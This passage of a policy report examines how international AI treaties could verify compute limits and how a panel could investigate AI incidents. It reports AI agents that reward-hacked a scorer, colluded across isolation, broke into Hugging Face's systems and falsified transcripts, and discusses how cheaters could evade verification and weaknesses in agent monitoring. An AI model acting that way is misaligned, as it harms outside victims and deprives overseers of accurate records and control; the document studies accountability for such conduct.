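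Limiting the connections between chips avoids some of these problems. Scher and Thiergart would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Connections within a group would stay fast, but the links between groups would carry only enough data to send out text, which is too little for the groups to train a model together. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. However, the links might be too slow for services that produce images or video.

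This also works much better for a high threshold than for a low one. A single group of 128 chips would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 226 days to reach 10²⁴.

Security features built into the chips could in theory give the clearest view, but their record is poor. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. If inspectors found an unfixable flaw in four million H100s, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

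Newer proposals therefore try not to rely on the host's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre, along with the time. A hash does not reveal the data, but changing even one character changes the hash. If inspectors later ask about a particular hour, the operator has to produce work that matches that hour's hashes, so it cannot invent a harmless story afterwards.

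The working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes a system that could be added quickly to existing data centres. Operators would commit to their records in advance. Inspectors would then sample the records at random and repeat the recorded work on several different kinds of trusted computer.

### Looking for undeclared sites

All these methods apply to chips that inspectors know about. The fingerprinting researchers say their work does not cover undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focus mostly on controlling known sites. They argue that finding hidden sites is the first task to become impossible as the threshold falls. If they are right, much of the research is strengthening controls on known sites, which a cheater would avoid.

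A search for frontier AI chips can start with public records. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify sites housing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million such chips, although it looked only for large sites. It also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. A government with inspectors and spies could locate more chips, but Epoch AI's search left 85 per cent of them unlocated.

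Satellites are the obvious next step, since big data centres have distinctive cooling equipment. They are quick to deploy and reveal nothing that a host does not already show to the sky. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, they reliably detect sites that draw more than 10 megawatts and may fail below that. To see what this means for a compute threshold, we need the number of chips that a training run requires:

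chips = C / (r × t)

Here C is the compute for the run, r is the useful speed of one chip and t is the time available. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts (1.2 kilowatts per chip), comparable to the demand of 5,500 American homes.

| Size of the run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Homes using the same power |
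| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 35 MW | 32,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 3.5 MW | 3,200 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.35 MW | 320 |

Satellites should be able to spot the sites of the largest training runs, but the smallest runs could fit in an ordinary commercial building. A site drawing just under 10 megawatts could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, so satellites alone cannot verify compliance with a threshold much lower than that.

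Even a limit of 10²⁶ is less safe than it looks in the table. A cheater could reach 10²⁶ in about a year at a site of just under 10 megawatts. The cheater could also spread the chips over 20 sites of 1.7 megawatts each. Google has already trained models across several data centres, and Scher and Thiergart think a government could easily tolerate the loss of efficiency.

The chips are also becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that has held since the H100 went on sale in 2022, the newest chips could do the largest run in the table on less than 10 megawatts. But the newest chips are also the easiest to track from the factory.

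Verification at lower thresholds therefore depends mainly on the registry. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about one in 700 of the world's frontier chips, so a registry that missed 1 per cent of them could miss enough for seven such runs at once. A run of 10²⁴ needs only one chip in 70,000, and a first count of 20 million chips is unlikely to be that accurate. A threshold around 10²⁶ therefore seems checkable with a good registry and satellites, while one at 10²⁵ would depend heavily on the registry. At 10²⁴, inspectors could still monitor declared sites, but they could not promise to find a site that a determined government had hidden.

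Once the parties track all new chips, a hidden stock can no longer grow, so searching for hidden chips matters most when the treaty begins.

### Hearing staff and whistleblowers

Employees may reveal violations that satellites miss. A whistleblower programme could let employees see some of what their employer has declared and meet inspectors regularly in private. It could also accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes simple and ready to use, but do not know how well the programmes would work. Interviews are similar, except that employees may reveal a violation unintentionally. Both can expose trade secrets, so the parties would agree in advance which subjects inspectors may ask about.

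Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. With 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. A small secret run might need no more than 20 people, and AI systems are taking over some of the engineering work.

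Assuming that insiders decide independently whether to speak out overstates inspectors' chances of detecting violations, because fear of punishment can silence everyone at once. The Soviet germ-weapons programme had a huge staff and still stayed secret for years. Whistleblower programmes would probably work better in the United States than in China, and Washington might object to that imbalance.

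The treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It goes further. To enforce a ban on certain research, its agency could interview researchers, monitor the jobs and whereabouts of people who had worked in banned fields, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The drafters cite David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a huge budget. So few people would be easy to monitor, but most democracies would find it hard to justify monitoring people because of what they know.

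Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the host country's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from these agencies. They are ready to do this work now, but other countries cannot easily check their claims.

### Inspections that nobody has to request

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that would combine several of these methods. Its main tool would be a Global AI Monitoring Network, which would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and the use of cloud services, plus any information companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and would visit others when the data looked unusual or a government asked them to.

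Some anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to risk accusing a rival. In the treaties the researchers studied, inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties did, so the design has some precedent.

Even a low rate of false alarms could lead to many needless inspections. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. If the network checked each one monthly and 1 per cent of checks gave a false alarm, there would be 60 needless inspections a year. Adding 5,000 smaller sites would bring another 600, compared with the 241 industrial inspections that the OPCW carried out in 2019. Governments would soon ask for a less sensitive alarm, and a cheater would try to learn its threshold.

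The Uppsala researchers add three warnings about their own proposal.

- Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.
- AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures would need constant revision.
- Dual use makes AI harder for inspectors to judge than a nerve agent.

Pay is probably the easiest of these to fix. A hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, while the 29,000 chips for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $870 million. But inspectors who could earn more in industry may also leave and take what they have seen with them. The dual-use problem matters less for a rule that requires large runs to be declared, since inspectors would only have to measure the run, not decide whether the model was dangerous.

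### What better analysis gives away

Daley argues that better technology would not necessarily let inspectors learn more while intruding less, because the same analysis that finds a secret training run can also extract secrets from the records of permitted ones. Routine compliance reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing base is. Combined with satellite images, hiring data and scientific papers, these records could reveal when a new model is due. A government would also have to consider what future AI systems could find in data that its rival had stored.

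More monitoring can therefore make a rival less willing to accept it, which is the familiar trade-off between transparency and security. The earlier numerical example allowed a deal at any detection rate between 33 and 60 per cent. If better analysis doubled what the inspecting state learned from the same visits without improving detection, the upper limit would fall to 30 per cent, below the lower limit, and no deal would be possible. If it doubled detection as well, the limits would not change. Nobody yet knows whether better analysis will improve detection faster than it increases what the inspecting state learns, and the prospects for a deal depend on this.

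Daley proposes protecting secrets through "filterability". The system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, because a promise to ignore secrets is not enough, and the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. In Daley's view, whether this can work against a determined government is conjecture.

An article in Lawfare is more hopeful, suggesting that the United States and China could use cryptography to check each other's compliance. Existing methods let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct, without showing the data.

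Both views have merit because they concern different secrets, a model's weights and the timing of its training. One yes-or-no answer a day for 100 days amounts to 100 bits of information, far too little to reveal the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, which take up 8 trillion bits when stored at 8 bits each. But the dated answers could still show when a laboratory was training and when it stopped, and the proof does not hide that. The parties could obscure this pattern by reporting at fixed times whether or not anything had happened, though warnings would then arrive more slowly.

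### Trials in 2026

Technical work on verification has progressed from papers to projects using a few racks of equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the Sheffield hardware firm Amodo, describes two of these projects. Amodo is building a pilot that taps the network traffic of one rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats the computation. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification tools. That team controls the test plan and publishes both its successful and failed attempts, so Lucid's results may deserve more trust than a developer's own tests.

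Both accounts come from the companies involved. Amodo also reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support such tools. The head of the firm, writing as tomsmilton, argues in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that Britain's AI Security Institute should join existing projects and then start its own, and admits to a commercial interest. The institute had earlier tested a related technique with Anthropic and OpenMined, running safety evaluations on a model while keeping both the model and the test questions confidential.

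These steps are small compared with a site of 29,000 chips. Baker and colleagues found grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one leading family of devices, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. They think a cheater could probably get round the technical methods until research has advanced considerably. An Oxford report from 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance*, is more optimistic, judging that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The two judgements are compatible, but there is little sign yet of such an effort.

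Some verification work may be ready sooner for a rule on inference, meaning the use of a finished model, than for one on training. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of the working paper suggests starting with checks on inference and relying on audits of finished models until the checks on training are ready.

### What remains hard

The example rule covers only large training runs, so a party can obey it and still end up with a dangerous model, either from a run below the threshold or by training an existing model further. These smaller jobs fall within the margins of error of the methods that work for thousands of chips, and extending those methods to every small cluster would mean inspecting universities and ordinary businesses.

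The use of a model after training is difficult to verify because inspectors would have to know about every copy. Someone who copies a model has no training run to declare, and a small model can run on a laptop. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights of powerful models in a few closely guarded data centres and monitoring activity there. They warn that security good enough to keep out the most capable governments could take many years.

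Efficiency gains weaken every part of the system, including the threshold. If training methods become three times as efficient each year and chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt, the power needed to match a given model falls by a factor of 4.8 a year. A model that took 35 megawatts to train would take about 7 megawatts a year later and 1.5 megawatts the year after that.

Baker and colleagues accept that no treaty can keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely this way. They propose that inspectors concentrate on the newest models, so that governments understand what those models can do and prepare defences before others catch up. If governments needed more time, they could slow the spread by limiting chip production and perhaps large research experiments, which Baker and colleagues describe as a costly option.

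## Who would settle a dispute over an AI incident

Inspectors who measure training runs can tell whether a country kept to a limit, but they could do little to establish who was responsible after a model broke into someone else's computers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and admitted it. If the developer had been in a rival country and denied involvement, investigators would not have been able to obtain most of the evidence.

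### From attack to attribution

The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11–13 July | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to unexpected activity by agents on its own network |
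| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes the connection public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

The two companies made the connection by sharing their findings. OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had left on an outside service and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while cleaning up after the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service.

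OpenAI had missed earlier signs. An alert on 27 June led its staff to a security test in which agents were exchanging messages they were not supposed to, and the staff on call let the test continue. The company's leaders did not grasp what this meant until after the attack. For nine days from 11 July, they could therefore have wrongly denied any involvement in good faith, and a government that relied on their word would have been wrong too. By the time OpenAI knew, Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

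### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI asked the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its account of what the agents had done, as OpenAI (2026) announced in July. It also invited researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits. OpenAI gave them:

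- about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board
- about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' actions and written reasoning
- conversations with nine of its researchers
- free use of its models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000

They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task.

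Hugging Face's own inquiry also found no malice, and one of its investigators, Adrien Carreira, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for test answers, while Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were more interested in the scorer. This difference hardly matters between two American companies, but if the victim were a defence ministry, its government would want to know exactly what the intruder was looking for.

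The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. They had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems. The agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

The investigators also could not read most of the material themselves. If the transcripts averaged a million tokens each, which is probably low because many were several times longer, they contained about a billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 33 working years to read that much. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They say these agents made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and might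 have lied without anyone noticing.

The inquiry's terms soon became controversial. In September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI, citing a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms and supplied data on only one week. Fortune (2026) also reported that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but almost all the records dated from 7 July or later. The terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own network.

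Within that scope, OpenAI shared more than the criticism suggests. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected for signs of intrusion. After the investigators complained of gaps, it added 1,196, some of them duplicates, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. A check of 100 messages suggested that the final set covered well over 95 per cent of the agents responsible for the relevant messages, though parts of individual transcripts were missing. The scope remains the bigger problem. Blumenthal pointed to nearly 20,000 posts, apparently by OpenAI's agents, that other researchers had found on an abandoned German website. Investigators limited to a few weeks and one main message board could not put those posts in context.

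### The same attack between rival states

Suppose the developer is in country A, the victim is in country B, and A's government denies that the developer's agents were involved. Countries setting up a treaty panel to resolve such a dispute would have to settle the six matters on which earlier panels differed, beginning with who can start it.

Country B should be able to trigger the inquiry alone, because a vote would give A's allies a chance to stop it. But the treaty would need a threshold. A single METR report in May 2026 documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, and a panel that had to examine every such case would have no time for the serious ones. A reasonable trigger might be unauthorised access to computers in another party's territory that either causes more than a stated level of damage or affects a stated kind of site, such as a hospital or power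 grid.

The request should also require both sides to preserve their records immediately, because stopping an attack can destroy evidence of it. OpenAI wiped and rebuilt the affected machines within days, as a responsible company would, and automatic resets had already removed parts of some transcripts.

Choosing investigators is harder when the governments are rivals. OpenAI chose its own, but B would not accept a panel picked by A's developer. An official of the treaty organisation could instead draw the members from a list agreed in advance, after each government had struck out a few names. Air accident investigation offers another model. The country where the aircraft came down normally leads, and the countries that registered and built it may send representatives. This rule would be harder to apply to an AI attack, because the victim's servers, the developer's servers and the services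 in between may be in different countries.

The panel would then need access to several kinds of evidence, each with its own secrets.

| Evidence | What it could establish | What it might expose | How to limit the exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Victim's logs | When the attack came, and from which addresses | Weak points in the victim's security | Give the panel a copy, and publish only a digital fingerprint of it |
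| Logs of outside services | Whether a neutral company saw the same accounts | Data about other customers | Ask only about named accounts and dates |
| Developer's transcripts | What each agent did and what it wrote about its reasons | Training methods and unrelated research | Read them on site, starting with those that match the victim's logs |
| Model weights | How often the model behaves this way in similar tests | The developer's most valuable asset | Run the tests in a secure room that the weights never leave |
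| Training data | Whether earlier training rewarded such behaviour | Data sources and methods | Let the panel submit searches and receive only counts |
| Staff | Whether anyone ordered the attack or ignored warnings | Almost anything | Agree on subjects beforehand, and interview in private |

For the worst cases, METR has asked for most of this access, including the right to run the models and search the training data. It expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

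The panel could use the victim's logs to test whether the developer had withheld transcripts. Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 automated actions. The panel could pick 100 of them at random and ask for the transcript behind each. If the developer had withheld the transcripts for 5 per cent of the actions and otherwise kept perfect records, the chance of finding at least one missing transcript would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent.

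Real records are incomplete, which weakens the test. The transcripts that OpenAI supplied covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board, so an honest developer might fail to explain about 10 of the 100 actions. A developer that hid another 5 per cent would fail to explain about 15, a difference that could be due to chance. The test would expose a developer that hid a third of its records, but not one that hid a few crucial transcripts. It also assumes that B's logs are genuine. A would probably dispute that, so logs from a neutral company would be better evidence than either side's.

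The panel could rerun the model, but it would learn only how often the model behaves a certain way, because an AI agent rarely does exactly the same thing twice. If the model broke out of a copy of the test in 30 of 100 runs, the panel would know that it could have carried out the attack, but not whether it did. A rival's model might break out just as often.

A panel would do better to grade the evidence for each claim separately than to apply one standard of proof to the whole case. It might have clear evidence that a certain model was involved, reasonable grounds to believe that the developer was running it, and no useful evidence on whether an official knew. The quality of the developer's monitoring limits how strong the evidence for any of these claims can be. According to METR's summary, two researchers who spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents found several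 new weaknesses in it. METR now argues that companies should protect such tools as security-critical infrastructure.

The panel could attribute an incident to a model, the organisation that ran it or a state. Under general international law, a state isn't automatically responsible for what a private company does, but it is responsible if it directed or controlled the conduct or later adopted it as its own. It also must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. Country A might also claim that thieves had copied the weights and run the model elsewhere. The panel would have to examine the developer's access records to test that claim, and it might be able to name only the model. It would be sensible to accept that limit and leave the state's responsibility to a court or a political body, because a panel of computer scientists has no special skill in judging what a ministry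 knew.

Rules for publishing an investigation's findings should be agreed before anyone knows what they are. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the METR and Redwood report. It allowed the investigators to quote 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. The investigators also negotiated a statement at the top of the report saying that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. A treaty panel could include a similar statement but decide on the redactions itself, after hearing from the developer. It should withhold technical details until the victim and others using the same software have fixed the flaws.

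### Bodies that already exist

Several international bodies bring AI experts together, but their mandates are to assess research or exchange information.

| Body | What its mandate allows | Could it investigate country A? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | A yearly summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military | No |
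| International AI Safety Report | Reviews of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how to manage its risks, without policy recommendations | No |
| National AI security institutes | Testing models, mostly by agreement with developers | Only if A consented |
| US–China incident channel | Messages between the two governments about AI incidents | No, but B could use it to ask questions if A and B were these two countries |

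The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Its first report was due at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the Bletchley summit and published its second edition in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed.

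Assessing science is a different job from investigating an accused state. A scientific panel assesses what models in general can do. It can rely on published studies and take a year without harming anyone. Investigators have to establish what one model did in a particular incident, using private records that the owner may want to hide. The Montreal Protocol keeps its scientific panels separate from the committee that examines countries in breach, and an AI treaty should do the same. If the UN panel started judging accusations, governments would fight over its seats and its scientific reports would get worse. It could still help investigators by describing agreed methods, such as how to tell whether a transcript has been altered.

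The national institutes have the most relevant skills. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation both employ people who test frontier models. But each belongs to a government, and the network of such institutes that nine countries and the European Union launched in 2024 did not include China. Country A would see an institute from B or one of its allies as siding with its accuser.

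Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue that even within the United States, no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts of the July attack. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they propose a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel evidence after a plane crash. The new body would investigate only when clear triggers were met and would protect confidential information. Congress has so far relied on questions, and IAPP reported that Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 to OpenAI ahead of a planned subcommittee investigation.

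### The American and Chinese channel

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Neither quoted passage defines an incident.

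The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports an investor asking whether the term "incident" covers a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of a channel between the governments. It also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government could assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A channel can carry such an assurance quickly, but the government receiving it needs a way to check it. An early message from Washington in July, for example, might have passed on OpenAI's denial, which was sincere but mistaken.

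US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun and that the two sides were establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to share good practice on testing models before release. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the two sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

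The two governments could make the channel more useful without a new treaty by agreeing on a short list of facts to exchange within, say, 72 hours: the times of the attack, the addresses involved, and fingerprints of any stolen credentials. Hugging Face and OpenAI needed little more than that to realise they were investigating the same event. The exchange would work only if both governments wanted to establish what happened, and neither would send such a list about an operation by its own intelligence service.

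### Disputes in the draft treaties

The treaty drafts deal mainly with disputes over compliance. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, a party concerned about another's compliance first asks that party for an explanation and can then turn to the treaty's agency, which may also carry out challenge inspections. This procedure, like the automatic inspections that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose, is suited to investigating a suspected secret training run. It would be poorly suited to the Hugging Face attack, because a developer could comply with every limit on training and still lose control of its agents.

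The Council of Europe's convention on AI is broader but weaker. Parties that disagree about it are to negotiate or use other peaceful means of their choice, including through the conference of the parties. Country A could therefore decline any method that involved giving others access to its developer's logs.

A drafter could fill the gap with a separate incident protocol. It would not need an agreed compute threshold, and countries that reject limits on training might still join, since any country with computers could be harmed by an AI incident. But inspections would fall mostly on the countries with leading developers, which gives them a reason to refuse.

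### A standing panel or a new one each time

Governments can set up a new panel for each dispute or keep a permanent one. With a new panel, they can choose members who suit the case, and they pay nothing in years without a dispute. Governments also find a panel easier to accept when they do not yet know whom it will accuse. The disadvantage of a new panel is delay. In 2013 the UN and Syria argued for months over where investigators could go, and AI evidence may not last that long. OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July, less than two weeks after the attack.

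A standing panel could demand on the first day that records be preserved. It could also keep its own computers and test its methods on old cases, which matters because the field's tools change every few months. But its members would become targets for pressure and spying, and a government that expected to be accused could attack the panel's budget or mandate in advance, as Russia did when it blocked the renewal of the investigators' mandate in Syria.

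A small permanent office with a long list of outside specialists would keep most of the speed of a full standing panel. The office would receive complaints, order both sides to preserve records and maintain the secure equipment. A chair would select three to five specialists for each case. Three people produced the METR and Redwood report in six days on site, so the team can be small if the developer cooperates. If the developer is hostile, the same work could take many months.

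### Experts who depend on the developers

Many of the people best qualified to investigate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and others have worked there, hope to, or rely on those companies for access. Even investigators who take no fee can have a conflict of interest. Wijk and colleagues disclose that METR depends on good relations with developers. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Their disclosure makes the report more credible, but a treaty panel could not ask country B to accept such a conflict in a case against a rival.

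METR obtained better terms in a pilot with four companies. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the published report, but the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". A legal duty to give access would go further, because an investigator who can return without an invitation has less reason to soften criticism.

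A panel needs company experts mainly as witnesses, which weakens the objection. The nine OpenAI researchers explained how the company had built its datasets, and three outsiders drew the conclusions. A treaty could divide the work the same way. Panel members would declare their shareholdings and past employers and stay out of cases involving those companies. Many members could come from universities, security firms and public institutes. The panel would probably still need some former employees of AI developers, because most details of how frontier models are trained are unpublished.

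The panel's software would also have to be independent. If a panel can read its evidence only with the help of AI, it should not depend on a model made by the accused, or by a company in the accuser's country. It could give the same transcripts to models from several countries and have people check the passages where the models' readings differ. That would catch many ordinary errors, but not those that all the models share.
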